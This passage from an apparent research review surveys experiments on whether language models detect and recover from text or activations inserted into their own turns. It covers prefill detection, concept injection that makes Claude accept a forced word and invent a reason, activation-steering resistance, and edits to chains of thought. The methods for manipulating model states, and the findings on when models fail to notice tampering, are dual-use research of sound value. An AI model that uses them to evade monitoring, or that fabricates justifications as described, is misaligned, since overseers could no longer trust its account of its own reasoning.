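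Asvin G. and Lindsey found something closer to a setting when they asked Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct to answer a question and then report whether somebody had prefilled the answer. The model's stored numerical record of the question appears to include the planned topic. The researchers replaced the record of an open question about food with the record of a question about haggis, so that the plan matched the prefilled opening. The probability of reporting a prefill fell from more than one half to below 1 per cent for four of five topics, and it fell to 16 per cent for the fifth. The opposite swap, which made the plan disagree with an answer the model had generated without a prefill, could produce a false report of a prefill for all eight topics.

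The swap worked even after the answer was complete, just before the model began to assess it. The model therefore seems to compare its plan with the text when somebody asks it to. This comparison uses different internal signals from those that track surprise. The model thus has a signal that responds to foreign text as it goes along, and a stored plan that it can compare with the text. These are most of the parts of a feedback system such as a thermostat, but these experiments give no sign that the comparison controls what the model writes next.

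Lindsey had found a similar dependence on earlier plans in Claude models. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026), he showed the model a sentence, asked for the first word that came to mind, and forced the answer to be an unrelated word such as "bread". When he then asked whether it had meant to say that, the model usually called it an accident. Lindsey repeated the trials, this time adding the internal activity associated with the forced word while the model read the sentence, before the word appeared. Claude Opus 4.1 now often accepted "bread" as intended and made up a reason for having thought of it. Adding activity for a different word did not have this effect, nor did adding activity for the right word after the answer. The model seems to check the word against a trace of what it was about to say, and that trace can be false. But here again, the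 model was responding to a question about the word.

*Sleight of Word Benchmark* (Cetoli, 2026) tests how models react to changes in their own text when nobody asks about them. While 19 open models answered simple factual questions, software replaced every "the" they wrote with an unrelated word, such as "canoe" or "lantern". All 19 assigned lower probabilities to the tokens that followed than to those in their undisturbed answers. Yet between 62 and 97 per cent of replies, depending on the model, became incoherent or got stuck on the inserted word, and only 12 to 48 per cent still gave the correct answer. Fewer than one reply in a thousand said that one word had been swapped for another. Some models did correct the text. One wrote "Canoeberra is canoeberra. Wait, I mean Canberra". Another, listing the days of the week, said that "hammock", which appeared before Monday, was a typing error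 for "Sunday".

Models that reacted more strongly did not necessarily recover better. gpt-oss-20B had the largest rise in surprise, but also the highest share of derailed replies and the lowest share of correct ones. The test was harsh because the software kept replacing words during the model's attempted corrections. Still, it shows that a disturbance can show up strongly in a model's predictions and also derail the text.

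### Reverting without noticing

Wang and colleagues measured detection and return on the same replies. They collected harmless either-or questions, such as whether the model preferred indie or blockbuster games, and kept those that the model answered the same way in all seven wordings. They then inserted an argument for the other option into the model's turn. A reply counted as a return if its final position differed from the inserted one. In a follow-up message, they asked the model whether any of its earlier words had come from somebody else.

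Claude Opus 4.5 flagged between 9 and 35 per cent of these insertions, depending on where they were, and never flagged an unaltered answer. One of the two outcomes often occurred without the other.

| Where the text went | Flagged it, but kept the inserted view | Did not flag it, but departed from that view |
|---|---|---|
| Start of the answer | 28% | 12% |
| A whole earlier turn | 4% | 28% |
| Written reasoning | 11% | 25% |

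How accurately the models detected inserted text had almost no correlation with how often they reverted. When another model reworded the inserted reasoning, Claude models became much more likely to flag it, but the rewording had little consistent effect on whether they reverted. Reverting depended on which option the text supported. The odds that a model departed from the inserted view were between 6.5 and 32 times higher when that view opposed the model's usual preference than when it agreed.

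The simplest explanation is that the question was still in the context and training had given the Assistant a strong leaning toward one answer, which a short argument often failed to outweigh. In the speaker calculation, that leaning is part of the starting value, before any conversation. The result for style fits less well, because an unfamiliar style should be evidence of an unfamiliar speaker and so make a return less common. The Assistant was also speaking throughout, so only an opinion about video games returned, not a whole character.

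The detection rates also depend on how researchers ask. When asked more explicitly and given room to reason, Claude Opus 4.5 identified 95 per cent of the insertions in its reasoning, but models that only had to continue a conversation almost never remarked on a replaced turn. Models can also respond to clues unrelated to the wording. In one set of transcripts, the testing software had left hidden formatting tags in the assistant's messages, and Claude Opus 4.5 cited the tags as a reason for disowning the messages. If a model playing a detective disowned the tax adviser's text for that reason, this wouldn't show that it had noticed the change of voice.

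Lindsey's method could test whether noticing the injected text ever helps the detective return. An experimenter could inject the tax adviser's words into the detective's turn as before, but in half the trials first add the internal activity that makes the model accept such words as intended. If the detective came back less often in those trials, recognising the foreign text would be part of what brings her back. The experimenter would also need trials with the added activity but no injected words, because activity associated with tax might by itself make the model keep talking about tax.

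## How a model returns to its task while it is being steered away

Activation steering changes a network's activations at every token, so any recovery has to happen while the steering continues. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) steered five models toward unrelated subjects while the models answered simple questions. The answers usually followed the steering, but the largest model, Llama-3.3-70B, sometimes broke off, wrote something like "Wait, that's not right", and returned to the question.

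In one case, a model was asked how to calculate a probability while being steered toward positions of the human body. It began its answer with standing, sitting and lying down. It then wrote "Wait, I made a mistake!" and gave a reasonable explanation of probability, with a stray reference to Snell's law, which describes how light bends. A judge gave the first attempt 0 out of 100 and the second 75. The remaining error is not evidence against a goal, since a simple heater also stays slightly off its target temperature under a steady disturbance.

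### Adding one feature at every token

Each layer of a network represents a token as a long list of numbers, its activations, and passes the list to the next layer. Steering adds a fixed list of the same length at one layer:

new activations = old activations + b × direction

Here b is the strength of the push. McKenzie and colleagues took most of their directions from sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks that learn to rebuild activations by adding up a few directions from a very large set. Many of these directions, called features, correspond to something a person can name, such as cooking terms. Adding enough of the cooking feature makes a model write about cooking, whatever the question was.

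The team used 38 everyday questions, such as how to add two fractions or fold a fitted sheet. For each question, they ruled out the 100 features most active in a normal answer and avoided features with abstract labels. They then adjusted b for each feature until first attempts averaged about 30 out of 100. Without steering, answers averaged about 91.

Another model, Claude 4.5 Haiku, judged the answers. It split each answer into attempts and scored each attempt, counting a new attempt only where the text explicitly started again.

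| Condition | Answers with a restart | Answers with a restart that improved the score |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B, steered | 7.4% | 3.8% |
| Each of the four smaller models, steered | 1.2% or less | under 1% |
| No steering (7,892 answers) | 0 | 0 |

The smaller models were Llama-3.1-8B and three Gemma 2 models with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters. Four other judges also found the most restarts in Llama-3.3-70B. The comparison doesn't show whether size, architecture or training made the difference. It may also slightly overstate the larger models' performance, because the team chose the steering layer for Llama-3.3-70B and for the largest Gemma after seeing which layer gave better results.

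Restarts were most common at steering strengths slightly below the one the team had set. Weaker steering hardly disturbed the answers, and stronger steering made them repetitive. Steering directions computed from Wikipedia articles, without a sparse autoencoder, gave much the same result, with successful restarts in 3.6 per cent of 278 answers.

All these figures leave out silent recoveries, in which an answer drifts back to its subject without an explicit correction. McKenzie and colleagues tried a second judge that looked for gradual returns, but it was unreliable. A person gave an average score of 3.3 to answers that this judge had rated at least 8 out of 10 for recovery.

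### The same text without the push

The model might restart because it detects the steering itself, as an unusual pattern in its activations, or only because it reads the off-topic words it has already written. To test which, the team placed the openings of steered, off-topic answers in Llama-3.3-70B's turn and let the model continue with the steering off.

| Length of injected opening | Answers | Restarted |
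|---|---|---|
| 500 characters | 200 | 7.0% |
| 1,100 characters | 192 | 13.5% |
| 1,500 characters | 177 | 11.3% |
| 2,000 characters | 109 | 11.9% |

About 95 per cent of these restarts improved the answer. When the team ran the same questions with steering throughout and no injected text, the model restarted in only 2 to 3 per cent of answers, and about half of those restarts helped.

Off-topic text is therefore enough to trigger a restart, even when there is no steering to detect. Steering also seems to make the correction worse, as one would expect if it keeps pulling the new attempt off topic. It is less clear that steering makes restarts rarer, because the team needed long off-topic openings and so left out questions on which the steered model had corrected itself early. Across all the questions, the steered model restarted in 7.4 per cent of answers, which is within the range for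 injected text.

The control shows that the model does not need to detect the push to restart, but the push might still contribute. Researchers could test this by leaving the steering on and replacing each steered word before the network processes it, so that the network reads only on-topic text. Any restart would then have to come from the push. McKenzie and colleagues did not run this test.

*Latent Introspection* (2026) makes such detection plausible. It reports that models can detect a concept that researchers earlier injected into their activations. The model, usually Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, wrote nothing while the injection was active, so it could not have learned of the injection by reading its own steered output.

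### Staying on topic after a restart

A restart adds new text to the context, and that text alone could keep the answer on topic, since a paragraph that starts out about probability is likely to stay on it. To test this, McKenzie and colleagues took 447 episodes in which Llama-3.3-70B had restarted under steering. They compared the text after each restart with two other steered texts. One was an answer with no prefix. The other continued an ordinary on-topic passage that the model had written without steering and that was as long as the text after the restart.

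On a 100-point relevance scale, answers with no prefix averaged 8.7, continuations of ordinary on-topic text averaged 30.4, and the model's own text after a restart averaged 54.5. Ordinary on-topic text raised the score by about 22 points, a little under half of the 46-point gain after a restart. Starting over cannot by itself explain the higher score after a restart, because the answers with no prefix were also fresh starts.

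McKenzie and colleagues offer three possible explanations for the rest. The model's own correction may be a stronger cue than a generic passage on the same subject, perhaps because it names the mistake. Restarting may activate other internal mechanisms. Or the model may use the steering as information about which direction to suppress. Only the last explanation would require the model to measure the steering.

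In this study, an episode counts as steering resistance only if the later attempt scores higher than the first. The average of 54.5 therefore seems to include only restarts that worked, whereas the average of 30.4 includes every continuation. Since about half of the restarts under steering fail, leaving out the failures could also explain much of the gap. A fairer comparison would return each episode to the words "Wait, that's not right", generate several new continuations from there, and average all of them.

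The software's repetition penalty could have the same effect. It lowered the scores of tokens that had already appeared, to prevent loops. After a restart, the off-topic words are penalized because they are already in the text, but after a clean on-topic passage they aren't. If the penalty was on during this comparison, it would have helped the restarted answers stay on topic. The experiment shows that on-topic text gives some protection against steering, but the evidence for any further resistance is much weaker.

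### What changes the number of restarts

The team also looked for features inside Llama-3.3-70B that contribute to restarts. They paired each of the 38 questions with its own unsteered answer, then shuffled the answers so that every question had the wrong one. They found 26 candidate features whose activity differed between the two sets. They then steered the model as before while holding all 26 at zero. As a control, they did the same with random features that were about as active.

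They also tried the opposite, instructing the model to stop and return to the question whenever it noticed that it was drifting.

| Llama-3.3-70B, steered | Restarted | Restarted and improved | Share of restarts that improved |
|---|---|---|---|
| No other change | 7.4% | 3.8% | 51% |
| 26 chosen features held at zero | 5.5% | 2.8% | 51% |
| Random features held at zero | 7.9% | 4.2% | 53% |
| Told to watch for going off topic | 31.7% | 14.8% | 47% |

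Removing the chosen features cut restarts by a quarter, and removing random ones did not. This is good evidence that the chosen features contribute to restarts, but most restarts remained. Some of the chosen features have labels that suggest hesitation or uncertainty, while others seem to concern document formatting. Many of the chosen features are no more active in wrong answers than in right ones.

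A check on 20 new questions is harder to interpret. Successful restarts fell from 5.0 to 3.8 per cent when the team removed all 26 features, but they fell further when it removed only 18 of them (3.3 per cent) or only the other 8 (2.9 per cent). Each condition had about 240 answers, so the counts were only 12, 9, 8 and 7, and the differences could easily be chance.

In a March 2026 post, AE Studio, the company where most of the team work, called the ablation result evidence for "dedicated internal consistency-checking circuits". The published paper is more cautious and does not claim to have isolated a monitoring circuit. That caution is justified, partly because the team found the features by comparing unsteered answers that matched their questions with unsteered answers that did not. The features may therefore respond to a mismatch in the text, which would fit the result with injected openings.

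The instruction made restarts more than four times as common, but each restart was no more likely to help. McKenzie and colleagues point out that the instruction may make phrases like "wait" more likely without engaging any existing monitoring.

Training had a similar effect on Llama-3.1-8B. The team wrote example answers that drift off topic, for instance from adding fractions to Roman aqueducts, followed by an acknowledgement of the mistake and a new attempt. They trained the model only on the correction, so that it would not learn to drift. With more of these examples in the training data, the model restarted more often under steering, but the share of restarts that helped stayed about the same. The model may have learned the phrases without learning to correct itself, or the continued steering may limit how good any second attempt can be.

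*Self-Correction Bench* favours the second explanation, since training did improve the answers there. A model has a blind spot of 65 per cent on this benchmark if it corrects 80 per cent of the errors in the user's message but only 28 per cent of the same errors in its own turn. The blind spot averaged 64.5 per cent across 14 models without special training in reasoning. Further training on 5,306 examples of correction reduced the blind spot by 76 per cent. These models were not being steered, so nothing kept pulling the corrected answer off course.

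The benchmark also suggests why models seldom correct themselves without such training. In the ordinary training datasets the researchers examined, the typical example contained no words such as "wait" or "hold on". In two datasets written by reasoning models, the typical example contained 30 such words in one and 170 in the other.

### Wrong steps in a model's own reasoning

Reasoning models restart far more readily than Llama-3.3-70B. Von Recum and colleagues tested how much interference these models can withstand by inserting up to five wrong steps into their reasoning on 326 logic problems. Between insertions, the model wrote one paragraph of its own. The table gives the percentage of correct final answers for four of the nine models.

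| Model | One wrong step | Three | Five |
|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | 99.8 | 99.3 | 99.1 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 98.4 | 94.3 | 93.4 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 95.0 | 91.5 | 88.1 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 63.4 | 48.4 | 45.6 |

Recovery depends much more on the model that continues the reasoning than on the one that began it. When QwQ-32B took over disturbed reasoning from the 1.5-billion-parameter model, it reached the right answer on 97 per cent of problems. When the smaller model took over from QwQ-32B, the figure was 67 per cent. How well a model recovers is therefore not determined by the earlier text, as it would be if the models were only copying a pattern in it.

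Expressions of doubt became more frequent after an insertion, then returned to their usual rate within about five sentences. They also appeared after harmless insertions. In one example, another model supplied a correct step, and the reasoning continued with "Wait, actually, that's correct" and an explanation of why. The model seems to check inserted text and then accept or reject it, rather than just rejecting unfamiliar text by reflex.

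Recovery also doesn't seem to depend on recognising that somebody else wrote the text. Napa, Singh and colleagues (2026) found in *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?* that four reasoning models detected edits to their reasoning only slightly more often than chance, even after a warning.

Other insertions are much harder to recover from. In *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?*, Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025) inserted unhelpful text before the model had written any reasoning of its own. Some of this text was reasoning about a different question. In the worst case, accuracy fell by 92 per cent of its original value, even though the larger models could identify irrelevant reasoning almost perfectly when asked. When the inserted text was short and irrelevant, the smallest model scored 1.3 times as high as the largest.

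Yang and colleagues read 30 of the largest model's failures on these short openings. In 28, the model had carried on with the irrelevant question. Yet 29 of the 30 contained at least one apparent self-correction, in which the model rechecked a step within the wrong problem. A judge that counted restarts would have mistaken these for attempts to recover.

Where the text was inserted may explain part of the contrast with von Recum and colleagues, whose models had already written some reasoning about the right question, but training also matters. In *Off-Trajectory Reasoning*, Li and Goyal (2025) took problems that all 15 of their models could solve every time and inserted part of the same model's reasoning about another problem. They did this at several points, including the start. On average, the models still solved 74.9 per cent of the mathematics problems and 59.1 per cent of the coding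 problems.

On mathematics, AM-Thinking-32B, which scored highest of the 15 models on ordinary tests, recovered 33.4 per cent of the time, while the much smaller Qwen3-1.7B recovered 98.4 per cent. Models trained on the output of a teacher model that recovered poorly also recovered poorly, even when the training examples contained only correct reasoning. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, improved recovery substantially. The ability to solve a problem and the tendency to return to it are therefore partly separate, and a model's failure to return is weak evidence that it could not have returned.

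### Recovery without a restart

Some models reach the right answer without correcting errors in their reasoning. In *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) inserted arithmetic errors such as 3 + 4 = 6 into solutions to school mathematics problems. In 55 to 78 per cent of cases, three models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 left the error uncorrected in the rest of their reasoning but still gave the right final answer. They openly corrected the error in fewer than 6 per cent. In one example, a model's reasoning ended with an answer of $20, but its reply gave the correct answer, $18.

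The models might have ignored the reasoning and solved the problem again while writing the reply. Phan and colleagues tested this by hiding the question, leaving only the faulty reasoning, and some silent recoveries still occurred. Another model, Qwen3-4B, corrected itself openly much more often, in 42.7 per cent of the school problems and 81.9 per cent of a harder set. Counting only explicit restarts would make Qwen3-4B look far better at recovering than the other three, but much of the difference is in whether the models write the correction down.

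The models were much worse at correcting their own errors. On the same school problems without inserted errors, the smallest of the three distilled models reached a wrong result in its reasoning 17.5 per cent of the time, and its final answer corrected only about one in nine of these. The comparison is not quite fair, because a model's own errors tend to occur on problems that are hard for it, while inserted errors can also occur on easy ones. Still, recovery from inserted errors may overstate how well a model corrects itself in ordinary use.

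### A working correction with a poor detector

In *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens, but Fail to Self-Monitor*, Theron (2026) separated how well models detect an error from how they respond to a signal of one. Four small open models solved mathematics problems and stated their confidence after each step. At the first mistake, their average confidence was still between 95 and 99.9 per cent. Theron then changed the stated figure at that step to 10 per cent and let the model continue. Compared with a figure of 95 per cent, this raised the rate of correct final answers by 3.7 to 22.5 percentage points across the models. The same change after a correct step lowered the rate by up to 22.8 points, because the models abandoned sound reasoning.

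A written expression of doubt sets off a repair even when there is nothing to repair, which is consistent with both text conditioning and error correction. A system that corrects errors responds to its reading even when the reading is false. For example, a thermostat with ice on its thermometer heats a room that is already warm. The problem with Theron's models is that the reading hardly changes when they make a mistake on their own.

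A model may fail to recover partly because its internal detection of an error does not affect its output. In *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026) trained a simple classifier on models' internal activations. Given one correct and one incorrect piece of reasoning, the classifier identified the correct one about 95 per cent of the time. The models rated their confidence at 4.87 out of 5 when they were right and 4.55 when they were wrong. Yuan and colleagues could not use the internal signal to correct the errors, and concluded that it reflects the quality of the reasoning but does not control it.

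For Llama-3.3-70B, text conditioning is the better-supported explanation of why restarts begin, because the injected openings produced them without any steering. The model could still be correcting an error, since it might detect the error by reading the text. A paragraph about body positions is a mistake only because the question was about probability. If restarts depend on that mismatch, the question acts somewhat like a thermostat's setting, and restarts resemble error correction more closely than a repetition loop does, because the copying circuit in a loop doesn't compare the text with a target.

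McKenzie and colleagues did not test this directly, but an experimenter could easily do so by injecting the same paragraph after a question about yoga, where it would be on topic. Restarts should then almost disappear. If they continued, something in the wording or style of steered text would be triggering them, regardless of the question.

Even a clear result would only be evidence about the goal of answering the question. The subject was the default Assistant, which was speaking before and after each restart. Nothing in the experiment threatened to replace it, since steering toward cooking only changes what it talks about. To test whether a character works to stay in the text, an experimenter would have to steer the detective toward another speaker, or toward saying goodbye, and see whether she finds a way to continue.
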